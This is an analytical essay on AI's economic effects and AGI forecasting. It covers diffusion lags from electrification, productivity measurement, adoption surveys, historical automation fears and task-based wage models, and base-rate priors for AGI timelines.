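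A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them near the shaft. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when owners put a small motor on every machine. They could then build on one floor, arrange the machines in the order the work flowed, and stop one without stopping the rest. That required new buildings, engineers who could design them, and cheap power from utilities, and an owner with a sound old building had little reason to hurry. When productivity growth in US manufacturing finally jumped in the 1920s, by about five percentage points a year, David attributed roughly half of the increase to electric motors.

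The technology analyst Azeem Azhar applies this to AI in *The business of AI*, from Faster, Please!. He compares today's office assistants to light bulbs in the workshop, and thinks the equivalent of the assembly line will take far more work and expertise. An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot may save a few minutes on each letter. To save much more, it would have to decide which claims need a person at all, clean up and connect its records, retrain or move staff, and persuade its regulator. Most of that spending is separate from the AI model and would remain even if the model improved.

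AI's errors create work that electric motors did not create in the same form. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) points out that a spreadsheet can spread a bad input but does not invent arithmetic, whereas AI can make errors that look right. An expert must therefore check the output and take responsibility for it, which uses up some, and occasionally all, of the time saved. The essay's example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations that its own review had missed and opposing counsel found. One filing is weak evidence about the average case, and checking should take less work as models make fewer mistakes. The need for someone to take responsibility may last longer, because a court will want a person to answer for the motion however good the model is.

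The most cited measurement of these delays comes from "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. That average is a bad guide to AI in the United States because it includes many poor countries and because, as they also found, newer technologies spread faster. But it covers only the time until a country adopts a technology, and the productivity gains can come well after that.

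### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021) that paying people to redesign a firm's work is an investment, but national accounts mostly treat their wages as a running cost. Suppose a firm has 100 people who each produce one unit a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning work for two years. Its measured output falls to 90 units a year during the redesign, and output per person rises by 15% afterward.

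| Year | Producing | Redesigning | Measured output | Output plus value of the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

In the official figures, productivity falls by 10%, stays low for a year and then rises by 28%. True productivity is flat until year 4, when 100 people produce 115 units with the help of an asset that cost 20 units to create. If the firm needs a 25% annual return on that asset to cover profit and wear, 5 of the extra 15 units only cover that return, and the real improvement is a little under 10%. In general, official figures understate productivity growth while hidden investment is growing faster than the stock of hidden assets, and overstate it once firms are mainly using assets they have already built. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity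 in 2017 would be about 16% above the official level if it counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software.

Weak productivity figures don't prove that AI doesn't work, because firms may be building hidden capital that will pay off later. But this theory is hard to test early on, because a technology that is about to pay off and one that never will can produce the same flat figures for years. The best early sign of a later payoff would be heavy spending on redesigning work. If firms are only buying chatbot licences, they are building little hidden capital.

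Some economists in the FRI survey used this argument. One expected hidden capital from the AI transition to deliver a delayed boom by 2050. The group's median forecast is milder, at 2.5% growth a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, though a slower-growing workforce should hold growth down in the later period. Most of the government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with are around 2% for the first period, and the two that reach the second are 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists' forecast is therefore about half a percentage point above the others in the first period and about one point above in the second. If AI accounts for that gap, they expect a delayed but modest gain. Slow diffusion explains the delay, but something else, such as bottlenecks, must explain why the gain is still small after twenty years.

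### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor gave the diffusion argument its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's transformative economic and social effects to take decades, and they separate four stages that people tend to run together. Researchers invent methods such as large language models, companies turn the methods into products, people and firms adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of them.

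In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan matches each stage to a different kind of evidence: benchmarks for methods, trials of whether a tool helps its users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the final adaptation. So a record benchmark score is evidence about the methods but only weak evidence about the later stages. The stages also depend on one another, because developers need feedback from real use to improve what they build. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this by comparing AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing itself, with Waymo, whose cars still didn't drive customers on freeways when the essay appeared, after some twenty years of development. (Waymo began offering freeway trips in November 2025.) Chess has complete rules and an immediately clear result, but a self-driving car has to deal with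 real roads in real time, and its mistakes can kill people.

According to Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, nobody can speed up diffusion by buying more chips. Narayanan and Kapoor think the use of AI in consequential fields such as medicine will trail its capability by decades. Their argument also applies to harms, since the frictions that slow AI's benefits slow many of its dangers.

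The word "normal" has caused some confusion. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as allowing for gradual progress to something like AGI over the next few decades, and objects that nobody would call such a technology normal. The objection seems fair as a complaint about the name, and it also shows that the argument is more about the speed of change than its eventual size. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written follow-up essays and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which contrasts their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They plan to publish a book in 2027.

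Professional forecasters have taken a similar view. In the central case of Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI*, AI spreads steadily and raises US productivity by about 3.5% over a decade, or roughly a third of a percentage point a year.

### How far AI has spread

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that AI is gaining users faster than most earlier technologies, many of which took decades to reach a majority of the population. Only about a third of American homes had electricity in 1920, almost forty years after Edison's first stations. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, finds that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

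The comparison favors AI because most people already owned the phone or computer they needed, and nobody had to run a wire to their house. AI's lead over the personal computer is also smaller at work. About 25% of US workers used a computer at their job in 1984, three years after IBM began selling its PC, though some used terminals connected to larger machines. Two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week.

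Adoption looks much slower when one asks how much people use AI, or what firms get from it.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18–64 who use generative AI, late 2024 | 45% | Bick, Blandin and Deming |
| Workers who used it for work in the previous week | 27% | Bick, Blandin and Deming |
| Workers who used it every workday | 10% | Bick, Blandin and Deming |
| Work hours with AI assistance | 1–7% | Bick, Blandin and Deming |
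| Work time saved, as a share of all work hours | 1.4% | Bick, Blandin and Deming |
| US firms using AI, 2026 | 22% | US Census Bureau |
| Firms reporting any effect on operating profit, 2026 | 37% | McKinsey |

When the first version of the survey appeared in 2024, Narayanan called it a "hype case study" (Fortune, 2024). He pointed out that its headline figure of 40% would include somebody who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month. He preferred its estimate that AI assisted 0.5–3.5% of work hours. His slides convert that into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that AI makes an assisted hour 25% more productive. He is right about the headline figure, but later versions of the paper raised the range for hours to 1–5% and then 1–7%. Both ranges describe late 2024, so much of the uncertainty comes from the method. The true figure for 2026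 is probably higher than any of these.

The share of firms using AI comes from the Census Bureau's regular business survey. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The figure depends heavily on the survey's wording. It went from about 10% to about 18% in late 2025, when the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function rather than only in producing goods and services.

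McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers larger firms that are keener on AI, which is why its 37% can exceed the Census figure. McKinsey's share had not changed in a year, while the share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents had risen from 27% to 40%. Solis (2026), in *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?*, cites a similar Boston Consulting Group finding that 5% of companies get value from AI at scale and 60% see little. Consultancies sell advice to firms dissatisfied with their results, so these surveys deserve some caution. Still, they are consistent with the table's general picture of wide but mostly shallow use.

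The PC is the most useful precedent because it also spread quickly among users. Its productivity boom began around 1995, fourteen years after IBM's PC went on sale. The same interval after ChatGPT's release would end in 2036. That is a longer wait than the laboratory leaders forecast, but much shorter than the forty years the dynamo suggests.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

AI may remove part of the friction that slowed earlier technologies. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, explain itself to staff and test some of its own work. ChatGPT offers a small example of friction being removed. Until August 2025, users had to select its slower and more capable reasoning models from a menu, and Sam Altman said that 7% of paying subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users did so on a given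 day. Within days of GPT-5 beginning to choose for them, the shares rose to 24% and 7%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect most people to ignore a better capability even when it was one click away, as they did before the change. But a change in design then multiplied its use almost immediately, which no comparable fix could do for factories built around line shafts.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor chose the wrong comparisons. Search engines, social media and smartphones are closer to AI than the PC is, and they took years to spread, not decades. The same essay adds that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own software, and probably the heaviest users as well. Both points seem right as far as they go. Smartphones, though, mostly changed how people communicate and spend their leisure, and the law firm and the insurer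 have more to rearrange. The essay's other objection is about logic. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it does not follow that AI resembles past technologies, since a slow transformation can still be a new kind of transformation.

The objection that matters most for timelines is that AI laboratories can adopt their own tools without waiting for anybody else. Their staff can use a tool the day they build it and check code by running it, with no regulator or reluctant customer in between. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance quickly while hospitals and insurers are still running pilots. The writer Derek Thompson raises a version of this worry in his account of the debate, noting that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

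In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a late 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson discusses a METR report that Anthropic had roughly doubled the rate at which it improved key metrics. He doubts that the jump means what it seems to. Even taking it at face value, he thinks most of the gains are in mathematics and coding, where a machine can easily verify results. He argues that a country that trained all its people in mathematics and sold mathematical advice to the world would not get rich, because the world doesn't want much of it. Similarly, an AI industry that excels at a couple of things need not transform everything else soon.

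Hanson's supporting evidence is weaker than his analogy. He says economists would expect total pay for programmers to rise if AI made them much more productive, and that it has not noticeably risen. That prediction holds only if customers buy much more software when it gets cheaper and AI doesn't replace the programmers. He also says AI firms' revenue has levelled off, which is hard to reconcile with Axios's report in September 2026, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion. His reply also assumes that the gains stay narrow. If laboratories used faster research to build systems that learn any job quickly, the slow work of adapting AI to each occupation would shrink too.

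Others argue more simply that AI still looks normal. The commentator Hanania grants that people in the industry were clearly right about how fast AI would improve, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Solis cites a *Financial Times* analysis of nearly 22,000 US companies in which the heaviest investors in AI had increased their white-collar staff by 10.2%, although thriving firms both hire more and spend more on AI. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that about 80% of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public in an FRI survey that spring expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like the world of 2026.

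The lack of visible economic effects four years after ChatGPT is weak evidence about the 2030s, since the PC had no visible effect on productivity by 1985 either. It is stronger evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, such as Dario Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment, though his forecast runs until 2030.

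## What economists learned from past alarms about automation

Amodei's unemployment warning is one of the latest in a long series. In 1772 the English writer Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see machines such as saw mills, because they would take work from thousands of people. Many economists have used this history to answer the AI companies. *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, by the New York Times reporter Casselman, describes economists' scepticism as "bordering on dismissiveness". It reports that they attributed predictions of mass job losses to a failure to understand the lessons of past technological revolutions.

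Two articles from 2015 set out these lessons most carefully. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, by the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, traces alarms about automation since the eighteenth century. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, by the labour economist Autor, explains why automation has not wiped out most jobs.

### Two centuries of warnings

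The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Their name now stands for fear of technology, but Mokyr and colleagues think this fear was only part of their motive. In Nottingham, where the riots began, low wages bothered workers more than machines did, but the wool croppers of Yorkshire clearly wanted to slow mechanisation down. Machines never caused large-scale unemployment.

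In 1821 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* to say that he had changed his mind, and that machinery was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". He reasoned that employers pay wages out of their capital, so an employer who buys a machine has less left for workers. He thought this would happen only in restricted cases, and that higher productivity would eventually raise saving and the demand for labour. Mokyr and colleagues still use him as a cautionary tale, which is a little harsh given how carefully he limited the claim.

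John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in 1930 to describe people finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He called this a temporary phase, and predicted that within a century incomes would be up to eight times higher and people might work 15 hours a week. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, thought the income forecast had done "pretty well", according to *Larry Summers, Who Always Has Something Interesting To Say* (2014). The forecast of hours did badly. The working week in US manufacturing had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and at that rate it would have reached about 25 by 2015. Econlib's *AI technology and work* puts the actual American average for 2024 at 34.2 hours. Autor calculates that an average US worker could match the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Hardly anyone chooses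 to, because people want more things than they did then.

The 1960s alarm about automation drew a more official response than the others. In 1961 Time magazine reported that new industries no longer hired more people than they put out of work. In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution", which argued that computers and self-regulating machines would produce almost unlimited output with less and less labour, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an income.

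Johnson appointed a national commission on automation in 1964. It reported in 1966 that overall demand for goods and services mattered far more for unemployment than automation did, and that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. According to a newspaper report that Autor quotes, the commission also recommended a guaranteed minimum income and government jobs for the long-term unemployed, which people who cite its conclusion seldom mention.

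In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years 2% of the world's workers could produce everything people needed. That deadline passed last year without the prediction coming true.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford produced the best-known recent estimate in 2013. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. They concluded that 47% of US workers were in jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

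Economists soon objected that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation. But Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at what individual workers said they did, and found that only 24% of those clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Their 2016 study put 9% of US jobs at high risk, and an OECD study in 2018 put the average across 32 countries at 14%. These are all estimates of what machines could do, not predictions of how many people will lose their jobs.

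### Why economists blamed the argument

Most economists concluded that the failed alarms shared a mistake, which they call the lump-of-labour fallacy. This is the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so every task a machine takes leaves less for people. But when a machine makes something cheaper, customers save money and the machine's owners make a profit, and somebody spends that money on other things that take work to produce. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith makes the related complaint that almost everyone he knows in San Francisco's technology industry believes AI's main economic effect is to displace workers, and that most of them have no concrete argument for it.

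Autor argues that most jobs combine many tasks, and that a machine that does some of them makes the remaining ones more valuable. His example is the cash machine. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of bank tellers grew from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch by more than a third, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40% more urban branches. The remaining tellers sold loans and credit cards.

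Bank tellers are a weaker example of a job surviving automation than they appear. Autor notes that deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, and that tellers were shrinking as a share of all workers. Teller jobs lasted for decades alongside ATMs, but their number has fallen steeply since 2010 as customers moved to banking by phone.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo combine both sides of this argument in one model. They treat production as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also makes output cheaper, which raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). Inventors and firms also create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as programming or running a clinical trial, and these increase demand for labour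 (the reinstatement effect).

In the simplest version, every task takes an equal share of spending, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. The average wage is that share multiplied by output per worker. If people start with 60 out of 100 tasks, labour's share of income starts at 60%.

| Case | Tasks people do | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 60 |
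| Machines take 6 tasks, output rises 5% | 54 | 105 | 56.7 |
| Machines take 6 tasks, output rises 20% | 54 | 120 | 64.8 |
| Machines take 6 tasks, people gain 6 new ones in place of old machine tasks, output rises 5% | 60 | 105 | 63 |

Losing six tasks to machines lowers wages unless output per worker rises by more than 11%. In this model, the biggest threat to wages therefore comes from mediocre machines that are just good enough to replace people but add little to output.

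Nothing in the model ensures that new tasks appear in time to offset those lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that from 1947 to 1987, automation reduced US labour demand by about 0.5% a year, while new tasks raised it by about the same amount. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by about 0.7% a year, and new tasks raised it by only half as much. The lump-of-labour fallacy is the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, but the fact that it can grow doesn't mean people will do the extra work.

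### Who the alarms were right about

Many individual workers were right to be afraid. Factories wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting quite quickly after 1815, and home workers' incomes fell while factory wages rose. Mokyr and colleagues cite one estimate that British wages rose by less than 30% between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. They add that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

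Historians disagree about that general delay, known as Engels' pause. Mint's *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* reports that they now play down its size. But even if average wages did better than older estimates suggest, the weavers still suffered losses.

Popular versions of the reassurance often leave out these decades. Econlib, for example, compares a textile worker's pay in 1800, about £4,800 a year in today's money, with the £29,000 that a skilled one earns now. Both figures may be right, but a weaver who lost his livelihood in 1820 died long before pay reached the higher one.

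### Horses

Mokyr and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to relying on this history, which is that AI may replace abilities that earlier machines left to people. The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity, but they couldn't read, compute or reason, so displaced workers and their children could move into work that needed those abilities. If AI and robots continue on their present path, Mokyr and colleagues write, it is "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different". They still judged lasting mass unemployment highly unlikely.

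The economist Wassily Leontief made the same point in the early 1980s by comparing workers to farm horses. Railways and the telegraph did not reduce the need for horses, because goods and people still had to reach the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Anyone extrapolating from those sixty years would have expected horses to keep thriving. But engines took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* extends the comparison to a possible "peak human", arguing that once machines replace mental as well as physical labor, people can add value only through "our smiles" and the mental work that computers can't yet do.

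Critics of the analogy point out that people, unlike horses, can learn new trades, own machines, vote for redistribution and prefer to deal with other people. These are good reasons to expect that people would not share the horses' fate, but owning machines or voting for redistribution would provide for people without keeping them employed.

Mokyr and colleagues rely more on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. It implies that people will always have something useful to do, but not that they will earn a decent wage. If a machine can do an hour of someone's best work for ten cents, no employer who cares only about the result will pay that person more than ten cents for it. Smith has argued elsewhere that wages could stay high anyway, because computing power is limited and its owners would save it for more valuable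 work. That is correct as long as computing power stays scarce enough, but we can't learn from the history of looms whether it will.

### Economists on their own reflex

Summers describes how economists learned to dismiss fears about automation. In *The Future of Work*, he recalls his teachers at MIT telling him that the people who worried about it in the 1960s were "a bunch of idiot Luddites". In a 2013 lecture, published as *Economic Possibilities for Our Children* (Summers 2014), he said that until a few years earlier he had thought the Luddites were simply wrong, but that he was no longer so certain. Yet The Economist wrote in January 2014 that most economists still "confidently wave such worries away" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2015).

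More economists have since changed their views. Anton Korinek, who helped organise a July 2026 open letter urging governments to prepare, says that electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt but AI may give them only a few years, according to Vesti.bg's *Икономисти срещу AI*. Autor's view has changed less than it seems. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider scenarios that extend to "complete human labor obsolescence", but Autor had already written in 2015 that no economic law guarantees every adult a living. Economists still draw on history, and Casselman (2026) reports in *Para entender como a IA vai transformar o trabalho* that they are now studying episodes from the Industrial Revolution to the Great Depression to help prepare for disruption.

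### From jobs to dates

The record of past automation alarms is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, because it shows how economies adapt to new machines but almost nothing about how quickly machines gain new abilities. The power loom and the tractor worked, and the alarms about them proved wrong because customers, firms and workers adjusted.

People can doubt that automation will cause a jobs crisis without expecting advanced AI to arrive late. In 1966 Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel prize in economics and helped to found AI research, called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems, and Autor ends his article by siding with him. Yet a year earlier Simon had predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which would have meant something like AGI by 1985. That prediction was badly wrong, though he was right about jobs in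 his own generation.

Frey and Osborne are a partial exception, because they did make a claim about capabilities. They wrote that, with enough data and apart from a few engineering bottlenecks, it was "largely already technologically possible to automate almost any task". Autor disagreed, and forecast that machines would not soon master most tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense. People can't write down the rules they follow in such tasks, a problem he called Polanyi's paradox. Machine learning offered a way around it, but he found the results underwhelming. Google had used 16,000 processors to recognise cats in videos, and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson had named Toronto as a US city. This was reasonable evidence for a cautious forecast in 2015, but it concerned the software of the day and went out of date much sooner than the evidence from the history of weaving.

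The reassurance from history also depends on technology arriving slowly. In 1767, the economist James Steuart wrote that machines would normally cause unemployment only if they arrived very suddenly. Infobae's *El apocalipsis del empleo a lo largo de la historia* (2026) likewise argues that past technologies didn't cause lasting unemployment because none spread fast enough. It cites a finding by the economist Robert Gordon that income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than 2.5% a year since 1300. Alex Imas told Casselman that a slow AI transition would look familiar, but that in a fast one "you can get really wacky things". Economists who aren't worried about jobs because technology arrives slowly are assuming slow arrival, so they can't use the past employment record as evidence that AI will arrive slowly.

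The record is also short. If we count six past alarms, all wrong, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few cases, gives the next alarm a one-in-eight chance of being right. The estimate depends on how one counts, but it is hard to justify near-certainty that the next alarm will be wrong from so few cases.

The history of automation can be a good reason to forecast a later date when the milestone includes jobs. FRI's follow-up survey of 2022–23 asked about AI that could replace human labour, which a forecaster might take to mean when most people will stop working. The later economists' survey asked about capabilities separately, and there history seems to have influenced forecasts about jobs rather than capabilities. Even in the survey's rapid scenario, according to Wladawsky-Berger's summary, economists expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in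 2050, compared with 62.6% today, and unemployment of only 6%. Some of the decline in the labour force share would happen anyway as the population ages.

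## Base rates of hype in generalist forecasters' reasoning

AI research, like automation, has a long history of confident predictions that failed, and the generalist forecasters in the XPT relied heavily on that history. Superforecasters earned their reputation in large part by first asking how similar cases turned out.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the method with a story from the 1970s, when he joined a team writing a textbook on decision-making for schools. The members privately estimated how long the work would take, and their guesses ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said about 40% had never finished and couldn't think of one that had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. He called an estimate based on the details of one's own plan the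 inside view, and an estimate based on similar cases the outside view. The similar cases form a reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose Good Judgment Project recruited the first superforecasters, found that they tend to start with the outside view, an estimate based on how often similar events have happened, and then adjust it a little. Suppose the question is whether a prime minister will leave office within six months. If prime ministers in similar countries have left office in 20 of every 100 years served, the starting estimate is about 10%. A forecaster might raise it to 15% because a coalition partner is threatening to leave the government, and then move it by a percentage point or two as news comes in.

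There is good evidence that starting from base rates and revising gradually works on short-range questions. Welton Chang and colleagues found in 2016 that a training session of less than an hour, which covered comparison classes among other habits, made forecasters 6–11% more accurate. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that people who revised their forecasts often and by small amounts did better than people who made rare, large changes. But forecasters could find many similar past cases for these questions. In a companion post on AI risk, Hadshar notes limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields like AI, to distant dates, or to events unlike anything before them.

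### What the teams compared AI with

Each XPT team wrote down the reasons for its forecasts, and Hadshar quotes many of them. One team thought its members disagreed mainly because some extrapolated recent trends while others looked further back, noting that "the concept of AI has been around for ~75 years" and that many optimistic predictions had failed in that time. Other teams wrote that AI experts had erred towards extreme optimism and that experts in any field tend to expect progress too soon. One suspected that Metaculus was also too optimistic about technology.

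Several rationales mention the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book made detailed predictions for 2019. One team treated him as an example of bold claims that didn't come true. Another listed him among people who had thought hard about the subject and might be worth deferring to.

A more technical version of the argument was that earlier approaches to machine learning had also expanded what computers could do before reaching their limits. Growth looks the same whether or not it is about to level off, so a forecaster can't tell from the curve alone when it will end. One team calculated that if spending on the largest training runs kept growing at its pre-2018 rate, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets. That trend did break, since no training run by 2024 had cost close to that much.

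The usual precedents for a levelling-off are the two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. In the 1950s and 1960s, after programs had proved theorems and played draughts, several leading researchers came to believe that general intelligence was a decade or two away. Funders then lost patience. A US report in 1966 led the government to cut support for machine translation, and a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to similar cuts to AI research in Britain. The second boom came in the 1980s, when companies bought "expert systems" that applied rules written by human specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases, and the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987.

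Two busts are a very small sample. Applying Laplace's rule of succession to them gives a third boom a one in four chance of ending in AGI, much higher than most superforecasters would have accepted in 2022.

Sceptics outside the tournament often add self-driving cars and nuclear fusion to the list. In the rationales Hadshar quotes, self-driving cars appear only as an example of progress, and fusion doesn't appear. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix eight years later, in October 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

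Brin's error is a reason to expect AI later than the laboratories do, but not decades later. Stretching Demis Hassabis's August 2025 forecast of five to ten years in the same proportion gives eight to sixteen years, or 2033 to 2041. This calculation understates Brin's error, because it counts service in one city as fulfilling his forecast, and one city is far from general use.

Fusion is a more discouraging precedent. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would learn to control it within two decades, and no fusion plant yet supplies power to a grid. But US government spending on fusion fell in real terms from the early 1980s, while spending on AI has grown enormously since 2012.

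People often infer too much from a record of failed predictions. Suppose a forecaster who had heard no predictions would give AGI a 2% chance of arriving within eight years. If enthusiasts always announce that AGI is near, whether or not it is, their latest announcement should leave the forecast at 2%. If they make the announcement half the time when AGI is far off and every time when it is near, it should raise the forecast to about 4%. It should lower the forecast only if enthusiasts were less likely to make it when AGI was near, which would be strange. So past hype is a reason to ignore the enthusiasts and keep one's starting estimate, which has to be based on something else.

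### Counting the failed years

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) tries to set a starting probability for AGI, which has never been built. Davidson defines AGI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He dates the field from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Epoch AI's visual guide to the report describes the model as treating each year since then as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

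We don't know the yearly chance of success, but every failed year is evidence that it is low. A standard formula puts the chance of success in the next year, after n failed years, at 1/(β + n + 1), where a higher β means success seemed less likely at the outset. Setting β = 1 gives Laplace's rule, under which the first-year chance is one in two, while β = 299 makes it one in 300.

The chance of failing next year is (β + n)/(β + n + 1), the chance of then failing again is (β + n + 1)/(β + n + 2), and so on. When we multiply these together for m years, almost everything cancels and leaves (β + n)/(β + n + m). The chance of at least one success within m years is therefore

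m/(β + n + m).

When the XPT took place in 2022, there had been 66 failed years. For 2030, m is 8, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 8/75, or about 11%, and β = 299 gives 8/373, or about 2%.

Laplace's rule is hard to defend here because it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, which is too high. Davidson preferred a first-year chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100, with one in 300 as his central value, after comparing AGI with reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build.

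| Chance of AGI, as seen from 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule (β = 1) | 11% | 29% | 42% | 54% |
| First-year chance 1 in 100 (β = 99) | 5% | 15% | 23% | 32% |
| First-year chance 1 in 300 (β = 299) | 2% | 7% | 12% | 18% |
| First-year chance 1 in 1,000 (β = 999) | 0.7% | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| XPT superforecasters, Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% | 20.5% | not asked | 74.8% |
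| XPT superforecasters, follow-up survey | not asked | not asked | 13% | not asked |

The superforecasters' 1% by 2030 and 13% by 2070 are close to the 2% and 12% in the β = 299 row. The match is partly luck, because the two forecasts come from different questions, so it doesn't show that the superforecasters were simply using a base rate. The 1% is the chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which he could do some time after it is built. The 13% refers to AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much, which is closer to Davidson's definition.

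On the Bostrom question alone, the superforecasters' answers no longer resemble the model's. Their medians were below the β = 299 row for 2030, between that row and Laplace's for 2050, and well above both for 2100. Treated as one person's forecast, these medians imply a yearly chance of about 0.1% until 2030, 1.1% from 2030 to 2050 and 2.3% in the second half of the century. In the model, the yearly chance can only fall, because each failed year lowers the estimate. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", 2060, is also earlier than the model's. Even Laplace's rule doesn't reach 50% until 2089, and β = 299 doesn't reach it until 2387.

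So a base rate can't fully explain the superforecasters' late dates. They seem to have expected AI to succeed eventually, for technological reasons, but to have been very suspicious of anyone who expected it soon. One team, for example, cited the tendency of predictions to be "wildly optimistic" in support of forecasts near 0% for 2030, 15–40% for 2050 and around 70% for 2100.

The first four rows of the table range from 0.7% to 11% by 2030, which is roughly as far as a base rate can narrow the forecast without other information. Given that range, a forecast of 0.01% or 60% would be hard to defend without strong further evidence. But the base rate can't settle the dispute in the XPT, where superforecasters said 1% and AI domain experts said 9%, because both forecasts fall within the range.

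The result also depends mostly on β. At β = 299, 66 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 366. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, raises the chance of AGI by 2030 from 2.1% to 2.5%. The 75 years of disappointment that impressed the XPT teams are therefore weak evidence for anyone who expected AGI to be hard from the start.

### Hanson's centuries

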